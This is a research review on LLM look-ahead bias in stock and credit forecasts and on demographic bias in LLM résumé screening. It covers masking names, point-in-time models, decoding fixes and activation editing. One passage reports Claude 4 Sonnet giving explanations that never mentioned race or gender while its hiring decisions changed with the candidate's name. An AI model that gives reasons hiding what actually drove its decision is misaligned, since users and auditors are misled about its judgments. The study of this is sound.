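Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish two ways a company's name can affect a forecast. In one example, a headline announces that Google will publish its results for the third quarter of 2019 the next day, which is neither good nor bad news. A model may label the headline bad because its training data included the disappointing results, which is look-ahead bias. It may instead label the headline good because the training data showed that Google did well in 2019 overall. Glasserman and Lin call this second error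 the distraction effect, because general knowledge about the company interferes with the reading of the text. Look-ahead bias can only inflate a backtest's results, whereas distraction can raise or lower them. Distraction can also continue in real use, since the training data still cover the company's past.

They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether each headline was good or bad for the company's shares. They then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They repeated the test with the company's name and best-known products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They used two sets of headlines, one from the web covering 6,723 companies and one from Thomson Reuters covering only large companies in the S&P 500. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage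 point.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Within the training data | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within the training data | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the training data | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the training data | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Masking raised returns in the period when GPT-3.5 could have known the outcomes. Since removing look-ahead bias can only lower returns, Glasserman and Lin conclude that removing distraction raised them by more. After the training period, masking raised returns for one set of headlines and lowered them for the other. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level, so it is unclear whether masking would help a real investor.

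They attribute the harm from names to overconfidence. With the Thomson Reuters headlines, when GPT-3.5 made a wrong call with the name and stayed neutral without it, the loss averaged 138 basis points. Correct calls of the same kind gained an average of 141 basis points and were slightly more common (5.2% of cases against 5.0%). The gains and losses roughly cancel out, so overconfidence doesn't explain much of the difference in returns. The strategy also weights headlines unequally, depending on how many companies are in the news that day, and this may matter more.

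### Using documents newer than the model

If masking lowers predictive power in a backtest, the model may no longer be able to recall the outcome, or the document may have lost useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, separate these two causes by using documents dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. The model can't recall what happened after that date, so any drop in predictive power from masking these documents must have another cause.

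They illustrate information loss with an announcement of 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost management at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

The main test uses 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues asked this model how likely it was that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. They did so for the original transcript and for two masked versions:

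- **Simple masking.** A named-entity recogniser replaces names, numbers and dates with numbered placeholders. It marked 18.9% of the text.
- **Iterative masking.** A language model masks the transcript, and a second model tries to identify the company and date. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text and the second tries again. This continues for up to three rounds. The procedure comes from *Entity Neutering* by Engelberg, Manela and colleagues (2025).

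### Measuring the information loss

Let R be the model's score for the original transcript and A its score for the masked one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Wu and colleagues write

A = ρR + u,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The term ρR is the part of the original assessment that survives masking, and u is a change specific to the document, uncorrelated with R.

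Suppose that the outcome Y depends on the original score alone, so that Y = μ + βR + ε. The masked score then has a coefficient of ρβ when used by itself, which is smaller than β. The more demanding test puts both scores in one regression:

Y = μ + b_R·R + b_A·A + e.

If masking only removes information, b_R equals β and b_A is zero, because A adds nothing to R except noise. If masking also removes a distraction, A may contain information that R lacks, in which case b_A would be positive.

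The loss varies between documents, and Wu and colleagues measure it with the anonymisation gap, |A/ρ − R|. Dividing by ρ, which is about 0.9 in their data, corrects for the average weakening of the scores. For a transcript with R = 1.5, well above the average risk, the gap is 0 if A = 1.35, since A/ρ = 1.5, and 0.5 if A = 0.9, since A/ρ = 1.0.

Under further assumptions about the noise, the coefficient of A among documents with a gap of g is β/(ρ(1 + g²)). The masked score is therefore 20% less predictive at a gap of 0.5 than at a gap of 0, and half as predictive at a gap of 1.

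Researchers can calculate the gap without knowing any outcomes. But with documents from before the cutoff, a large gap may also result from memorized information that the model uses when the name is visible, so the gap alone can't distinguish information loss from bias removal.

### Results for credit downgrades

| Transcript | Coefficient by itself | Coefficient beside the original score | Companies still identifiable |
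|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.061 | – | – |
| Simple masking | 0.047 | −0.012 | 66.9% |
| Iterative masking | 0.049 | −0.007 | 9.0% |

Companies whose original score was one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For the masked scores, the difference was only 4.7 or 4.9 points. Neither masked score adds detectable predictive power when the original score is also included. This test isn't very precise, because the effects of two scores with a correlation of 0.9 are hard to separate. The coefficient of −0.012 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.045 to 0.021, so the masked score could still make a small contribution.

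Also as expected, an increase of one standard deviation in the gap made the masked score about 37% less predictive with simple masking and 24% less predictive with iterative masking.

Wu and colleagues tested directly for look-ahead bias by adding calls from the year before GPT-4o mini's training cutoff. If the model remembered downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better in that year, but they did not. This result may not apply to older documents. People keep writing about events for years, so a model has probably seen less about the last year of its training data than about earlier years.

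The pattern was weaker for share prices. The original scores for a call's tone predicted returns around the announcement better than the masked ones, with coefficients of 2.49 against 2.33 for both kinds of masking. But when the regression also included the original score, the masked scores still had significant coefficients of about 0.8. Masking could have produced this result by removing a distraction, but so could noise, since two imperfect readings of a transcript usually predict better than one.

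### What the model loses

Wu and colleagues then restored one type of entity at a time. Restoring only numbers and dates raised the coefficient from 0.047 to 0.058, close to the original 0.061, and restoring only people and organisations had the same effect. Restoring places gave 0.049, and restoring everything else gave 0.051. Numbers and organisations make up more of a transcript than places do, so part of the difference may come from how much text each step restored.

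Deciding what to mask is difficult because a detail such as an exact revenue figure helps a model judge a company's finances but can also identify the company.

To see how the model's reading changed, Wu and colleagues had it score each transcript on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote a passage in support of each score. They distinguish two kinds of change:

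- **Displaced evidence.** The model no longer finds evidence for a factor, or it cites a different passage. For competitive position, only 34% of the original quotes survived simple masking.
- **Changed interpretation.** The model cites the same passage but gives it a different score. With simple masking, scores for liquidity and three other financial factors rose by three to four points on average, so the model became more pessimistic.

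A uniform rise in the scores wouldn't make them less predictive. The loss arises because masking changes some companies' scores more than others'.

To divide the loss between the two changes, the researchers built one composite score with only the evidence replaced and another with only the interpretation changed. They compared how well each predicted downgrades and averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be added. The change in interpretation accounted for 59% of the loss and the change in evidence for 41%, and the split was almost the same for both kinds of masking.

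These shares depend on the model having based its scores on the quotes, which is uncertain because a model can choose a quote to fit a score. Some quotes would probably also change if the model scored the original transcript twice, and a second run would show how many.

### Companies that remain identifiable

After simple masking, GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 66.9% of the transcripts. The remaining text may describe the company's products, markets or a recent event, which are proxies for its name. Iterative masking reduced the figure to 9.0%, perhaps because paraphrasing also removes distinctive wording. A stronger model might recognise more companies than GPT-4o mini did.

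The more thorough method lost no more information than simple masking, since its scores predicted downgrades about as well. On these results, simple masking is the worse choice because it gives much less protection. Still, a model that can name a company when asked doesn't necessarily use information about that company from its training when making a forecast.

### Why the two studies differ

The results of Glasserman and Lin and of Wu and colleagues fit together if the effect of masking has three parts. Provided the masking really hides the company,

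original performance − masked performance = look-ahead bias + information lost − harm from distraction.

In the first study, the left side is negative for headlines from the training period, so distraction outweighed the other two terms combined. In the second, look-ahead bias is zero by design and the left side is positive, so the information lost had a larger effect than the distraction removed.

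The studies differ in their models, their texts and what they mask. The kind of text can't fully explain their different results, because Wu and colleagues repeated their test on 52,716 news headlines and the original headlines again predicted returns better than the masked ones. With both scores in the regression, the coefficient was 0.31 for the original headlines and 0.13 for the masked ones, although each score did almost equally well by itself.

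The extent of masking is a more likely reason. Glasserman and Lin hid only the company in question and its products, leaving numbers, dates and other companies in place. They tried an off-the-shelf recogniser from spaCy, the software library Wu and colleagues used for simple masking, but rejected it because it often removed important content. The model's age may also matter, if GPT-3.5 was more easily distracted than later models.

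An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both models on the same headlines, published after their training cutoffs, with narrow and full masking, and comparing the results for large and small companies. If narrow masking helped both models with large companies, distraction would be a general problem, but if it helped only GPT-3.5, distraction would be a weakness of that model.

According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between original and masked performance as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Under the three-part equation, information loss only loosens this bound, but harmful distraction invalidates it. For the Thomson Reuters headlines, the bound would be −3.1 basis points, although look-ahead bias can't be negative. The bound also fails if the model recognises the company despite the masking, because some look-ahead bias then remains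 in the masked result.

Anonymisation works better for showing that a text has any predictive value. If a thoroughly masked document still predicts the outcome, memory of the company is an unlikely explanation. Under Wu and colleagues' model, the original text would predict the outcome better than the masked version.

Researchers can also test for look-ahead bias without masking anything. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimated how likely the model was to know an outcome by asking about it without showing the model the document. They found that forecasts from headlines and earnings calls were more accurate where this likelihood was high.

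### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before a forecast's date can't have learned what happened afterwards, so the document can keep all its names and numbers. What the model learned about the company's past may still interfere with its analysis of the document.

Sarkar's StoriesLM (2024) is an early series of such models, trained on historical news. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built two series with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. One series, ChronoBERT, has 149 million parameters. Old text was so scarce, at only 7 billion tokens from before 2000, that they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same text more than 70 times. To check for leaks, they had each version complete a sentence about the winner of a presidential election. No version named a president who first won office after its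 cutoff.

He and colleagues then predicted next-day returns from headlines between 2008 and 2023. They turned each headline into an embedding and fitted a regression on earlier months to link embeddings to returns. They compared the models by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility.

| Model | Language benchmark (GLUE) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT, latest version available at the time | 84.7–85.5 | 4.80 |
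| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.3 | 4.90 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 4.18 |
| StoriesLM, trained on text up to 1963 | 79.4 | 3.42 |

Llama's training data covered the whole test period, but its advantage over ChronoBERT was not significant. He et al. conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. The better evidence for this is that later versions of ChronoBERT did no better than earlier ones on the same headlines. The comparison with Llama is not enough on its own, because Llama is also more than 50 times as large.

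Larger models of this kind now exist, but they remain weaker than ordinary ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained yearly versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens. They say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little, but their 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. In their trading test, versions limited to earlier text did nearly as well as the final version, which had seen the whole period.

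Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, found more look-ahead bias. They trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and each training run took about 2,000 GPU hours. They asked each model whether a headline was good or bad news, instead of fitting a regression to embeddings. Replacing the model from the year before with the 2024 model raised the return associated with one standard deviation of the score from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points.

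They also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. It comes from a regression on the earlier version's score, s_f, and on the difference between the two versions' scores, s_b − s_f:

β1·s_f + β2·(s_b − s_f) = (β1 − β2)·s_f + β2·s_b.

β2 is the weight on the later version's score when both scores are present. It can be positive without any look-ahead bias, because two noisy scores usually predict better than one. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is therefore the safer estimate.

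Some studies may find more bias than others because they use the model differently. A model asked for a verdict can answer from memory. If researchers instead run a regression on the model's embeddings, the regression has to learn from past data which features predict returns, and a remembered event from one company's future may not fit any general pattern.

Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, shows that the bias also depends on the task. Brini trained small yearly models on 412,248 earnings calls. Later versions were no better at forecasting returns, but in one series they were better at finding the passage that answered an analyst's question. A system that looks up documents before forecasting can therefore let in later knowledge through its search component, even if its language model has none.

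### Suppressing later knowledge in an existing model

Retraining a leading model for every year would be far too expensive, so researchers have also tried to suppress knowledge of later events in models that are already trained. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) adapts context-aware decoding, which subtracts the output the model gives without the document. Its method, FinCAD, instead subtracts the output of a prompt designed to make the model recall how a share performed.

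FinCAD sets α, the strength of the subtraction, separately for each company and date. It prompts the model to say whether the share price rose or fell after that date, and α is positive only if the model is more confident than usual for that company. It also reduces α if the model's confidence hardly varies between dates, since consistently rating Nvidia as a good company doesn't show recall of a particular outcome. This targets look-ahead bias but leaves in place much of the general knowledge that causes the distraction effect.

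In a simulation from 2010 to 2020, the model Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 by trading Nvidia shares. With FinCAD, it made only $237,000. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, FinCAD made no difference. The lower return in the earlier period doesn't prove that FinCAD removed only the model's memory of what happened, for the same reason that a loss from masking doesn't.

A better test is whether a backtest ranks models in the same order as their later performance. Li and colleagues compared eleven models trading a fund that follows the S&P 500. The rank correlation between the models' results in 2010–2020 and in 2025 was 0.779 without any remedy, 0.846 with FinCAD and 0.547 with masked names. This favours FinCAD, but the evidence is thin, with only eleven models, one fund and one year of later data. It is also an unusual test of masking, because the models received price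 summaries instead of news or company reports, and an index fund's name gives little information about any business.

FinCAD also had side effects. Depending on the model, average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose by up to 2.2 points or fell by up to 4.3, and one model lost 21 points on school mathematics.

Divergence decoding uses two small models to correct a large one. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one on the information to be forgotten and the other on information to be kept. At each step, the method adds a multiple of the difference between their scores to the large model's score:

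adjusted score = score(large) + α · (score(keep) − score(forget)).

This made a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model much less likely to name mergers it had memorised, with almost no loss on a general knowledge benchmark. However, the small models have to write in the same format as the large one. If one predicts a bullet point where another predicts a company's name, the difference between their scores reflects format instead of knowledge.

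Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, changed the model's activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. To find features related to time, they gave models old questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Choosing the market's favourite suggested that a model was using only information available at the time, while choosing an outcome that had seemed unlikely but did happen suggested that it was using later knowledge.

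Merchant and Levy then asked the models which companies a firm might buy, or what would drive a drug company's growth, as of a past date. Strengthening a feature linked to awareness of time reduced mentions of later events in the models' answers. Weakening the features linked to later knowledge had no such effect. For Gemma 3, only one of five candidate features was useful, and some features in another model seemed to work only by confusing it about the date. Steering also did not reliably change the answers to the original market questions. Merchant and Levy suggest that a model steered away from the real outcome may still lack information about what people expected at the time.

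## Hiring: removing names from résumés or editing the model's internal representation

An employer who uses a language model to screen applications usually wants it to ignore the applicants' names. A company's name can help a model interpret an earnings call, but a person's name isn't a qualification, and it suggests the applicant's gender and race. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) used US voter registration and mortgage records to find first names that indicate one racial or ethnic group with a probability above 0.8. The list has 320 names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four groups.

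There is rarely a true label for who should get an interview. Nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and an employer's past decisions may contain the bias the remedy is supposed to remove. Researchers therefore rely mainly on swap tests with matched résumés, a method from field experiments on human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. With a language model, researchers submit the same résumés under two sets of names and compare the acceptance rates. Masked résumés pass this test automatically, so a useful test of masking has to look for other cues that reveal gender or race.

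### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity. They added names and pronouns to about 110 real IT résumés and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. With a simple prompt, the average racial gap in interview rates was two percentage points or less for every model.

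They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap of Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 to nearly 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the significant gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description mentions diversity, but removing those passages made little difference.

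Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the three commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap nearly disappeared. Adding an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back.

The model's explanations didn't reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's identity, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. When one résumé describing a long career in military IT had the name "Tamika Williams", the model recommended an interview, calling the skills transferable, but when the name was "Todd Baker", it rejected the candidate, calling the same background a weakness.

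### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model's activations. Affine concept editing finds the direction in which the activations for two groups differ, then gives every activation the same neutral position along that direction. In each layer of the model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Average the activations for texts about each group, for example people with typically Black and typically White names. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
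2. Take the difference r₁ − r₂, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along this direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every token, for both race and gender. They calculate the averages from short artificial scenarios instead of résumés, so applying the edit to résumés also tests whether the directions work on a different kind of text.

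Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, with equal standard deviations, and that the group averages are (8, 9) and (2, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 12 and 2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 7. Now take one résumé under two names:

| | Name from the first group | Name from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (12, 6) | (6, −2) |
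| Position along u | 12 | 2 |
| After affine editing | (12, 6) − 5u = (9, 2) | (6, −2) + 5u = (9, 2) |
| With the position set to zero | (12, 6) − 12u = (4.8, −3.6) | (6, −2) − 2u = (4.8, −3.6) |

Both versions end up at (9, 2), so the rest of the model processes them identically. The simpler edit in the last row removes the whole component along u. This also makes the two versions identical, but it moves them to position 0, far from the usual average of 7. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that this edit severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, although it worked for two others.

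The two versions match here because the names differ only along u. If the second name had produced (10, −5), which is also at position 2, the edit would have moved it to (13, −1), and later layers could still have told the two names apart.

### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open-weight models. The table gives the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points, when the prompt included the details about Meta. Each gap is averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black candidates. The college columns come from a separate experiment in which the résumés had no names. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

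| Model | Gap from names | After editing | Gap from colleges | After editing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gap in their tests was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. With a single instruction, the gap between men and women was still as large as 5.4 points for Gemma-3 12B.

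The loss on MMLU ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model assesses résumés, and the edit sometimes changed those assessments for both White and Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 48% of the White versions and 59% of the Black ones. After the edit, it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap alone would have put the common rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit also made the model more lenient. Mistral became stricter, accepting about 33% of both groups, close to its original rate for White candidates. A swap test can't determine which standard is better. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by 1.8 points at most.

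The average gap between groups can also be near zero when individual decisions depend on the name, if the effects cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise each résumé under eight names and two models score the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored only the sentence assessing the candidate in Gemma's summaries, its scores didn't differ significantly between groups. But with a pass mark of 6, swapping one name for another changed whether the candidate passed in 8.8% of comparisons, compared with 5.6% when GPT-4o-mini scored the résumé itself.

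Much of this instability isn't specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the assessment, running the model again with the same name also changed it greatly. Masking would remove only the instability that the name causes. Karvonen and Marks compare acceptance rates, so their results don't show how many individual decisions still depended on the name after the edit.

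### Proxies in anonymised résumés

In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks used college affiliation as a proxy for race. They removed the names and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. A program that masks only the applicant's name would leave such a line in a real application.

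Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. For Mistral, this was about two-thirds of the gap that names had produced. Editing reduced the gap to between 0.3 and 2.1 points across the four models, and in two of them the remaining gap favoured the other group. Masking the college too would prevent the inference, but it would also hide where the candidate studied.

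A college also indicates prestige, region and academic focus, so the models may not have been reacting to race alone. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race was involved is that the edit worked even though they computed its directions from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the direction that separates the two groups of texts may also contain other things the model associates with race.

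A language model can also add proxies for gender when it writes a résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 male and female names of German or Turkish origin, and had them write German résumés. They then removed the names, converted gendered job titles to neutral forms, and trained a simple word-based classifier to predict the gender of the missing name. It was right for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 67.0% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, compared with 50% by chance. The same method could hardly tell whether the missing name was German or Turkish.

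The best clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often chose *Fachmann*, and Gemini chose *Profi*. The profiles were the same for every name, so the difference must have come from the name in the prompt. Names should therefore be masked before a language model writes or summarises a résumé, because removing them afterwards leaves these word choices in place. Leininger and colleagues caution that a screening model might not use a clue even if a classifier can find it.

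### How much of a salary gap comes from the name

Keita and colleagues measured how much of a gap comes from the name and how much from the wording. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and left the candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills unchanged. Each version had a matching name, title and pronouns, a line about memberships, and gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

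Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once when told to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Asking the models to consider only the name usually widened the gap. Assigning the senior role had small and mixed effects, which is further evidence that instructions are an unreliable remedy.

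To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, the researchers swapped the headers (name, title and pronouns) between the male and female versions of 300 résumés and left the descriptions unchanged. The table shows how much the male header and the male wording each raised the estimated salary. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: header | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: header | Senior expert: wording |
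|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

The header had a detectable effect in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap and the wording accounted for the rest. Deleting the header would therefore leave a substantial gap. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the gap would fall from 2.50% to about 1.03%, and for Mistral from 3.67% to about 2.48%. For GPT-4o-mini, deletion would probably make little difference. These estimates assume that the wording has the same effect without a header, which Keita and colleagues didn't test.

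The proportions also depend on the wording of the descriptions, which the researchers generated with a language model. They did not check with human readers how gendered the descriptions seemed, and they gave every candidate a stereotypically male or female one. Real men and women don't describe themselves so consistently, so wording may matter less in practice. Some phrases also suggest relevant experience, such as "senior manager" in a male version, which may justify a higher salary estimate. A program that deleted that phrase would remove legitimate information along with a clue to gender.

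Editing the gender direction might reduce the effect of gendered wording, as editing the race direction reduced the effect of a candidate's college. This is a guess, because Keita and colleagues tested no remedy and Karvonen and Marks didn't test gendered wording.

### Disagreement about who benefits

Studies differ on which group language models favour, but the results may be compatible because they concern different decisions. Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for women in interviews, while Keita and colleagues found one for men in salaries. The 2024 study by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. When the models chose among eight candidates with different names, White women were the most frequent choice in 28 of 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 26 for Llama 3. But both models suggested lower pay for women when recommending salaries based on biographies,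 in most of the occupations with a significant difference.

Newer results are mixed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups. The studies use different models, prompts and tasks, and Karvonen and Marks showed that changing the prompt alone can create a gap of several points.

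This disagreement is an argument against remedies that give one group a fixed bonus, since the bonus could widen the gap in another model or task. Engineers can use masking or affine editing without first knowing which group a model favours.

### What can remain after erasure

Affine concept editing is a form of concept erasure, which removes an attribute such as gender from a model's internal representation. The older erasure methods are linear. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for an edit that makes the groups' average representations identical, so that a linear probe can learn nothing about the attribute from the data used to compute the edit. Karvonen and Marks's version of affine concept editing doesn't guarantee this. They rescale the coordinates, so the direction u may not run exactly from one group's average to the other's, and the averages can still differ after the edit.

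Groups with equal averages can still differ in nonlinear ways. Suppose that after an edit, one coordinate is always 0 for women and is −1 or 1 equally often for men. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from this coordinate, but squaring it reveals the person's gender every time. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use such a pattern.

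In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied existing erasure methods to BERT's representations of short professional biographies, then trained several nonlinear classifiers to recover the person's gender. Even after the best existing method, the most successful classifier was 8 points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. When BERT had first been fine-tuned to recognise occupations, the difference was 14 points.

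Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, repeatedly transforms the representation to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships, while trying to preserve information about the person's occupation. Afterward, gender could be predicted only at about chance level, but occupations were also harder to predict. This loss was small with representations from a larger DeepSeek model when the method could use occupation labels, and greater with BERT. Akbari and colleagues did not test affine concept editing.

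Earlier nonlinear methods trained a model to prevent a classifier from detecting the attribute. According to *LEACE*, researchers could often recover the attribute by training a new classifier afterwards. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also describes erasure by these methods as often incomplete.

Complete erasure can cause a different problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that a representation can hide an attribute overall and still reveal it among people with the same task label. Suppose most nurses in the data are women and most engineers are men. A representation that reveals someone's occupation would normally also give a clue to their gender. It can hide gender overall only if something else cancels that clue, so it must represent male and female engineers differently. This matters in hiring because employers mostly compare people in the same occupation.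 The paper also warns that even the guarantee against linear probes may fail on new data, because developers estimate the edit from a limited sample.

The gaps in the edited models' decisions were small in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, so none of this means that those models used hidden traces of race. But editing may not work as well elsewhere. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems based on language models, found that removing a gender direction reduced the internal difference between prompts about men and women but might only redistribute gender's effect on the recommendations. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of steering activations have difficulty equalising outcomes between groups, and instead uses reinforcement learning to search for edits that equalise them.

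### Access to the model and choice of attribute

Editing requires access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could edit the four open-weight models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which also showed similar bias. An employer who uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface can mask the names but would depend on the provider to apply the edit.

Engineers must also choose which attributes to edit and find example texts for each group. Karvonen and Marks covered only two racial groups and two genders, so their edit wasn't designed to correct a penalty for disability, for example. Removing the name hides all the signals it carries, including ones nobody thought to test, such as its association with income or citizenship. But it doesn't hide a disability mentioned elsewhere in the résumé.

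An employer with an open-weight model can use both remedies, as Karvonen and Marks did in the college experiment. Removing the names guarantees that they have no direct effect, and editing the model's internal representation can then reduce the influence of proxies such as colleges. The employer would still need to test both together with its own job descriptions and instructions, because the gaps changed so much from one prompt to another.
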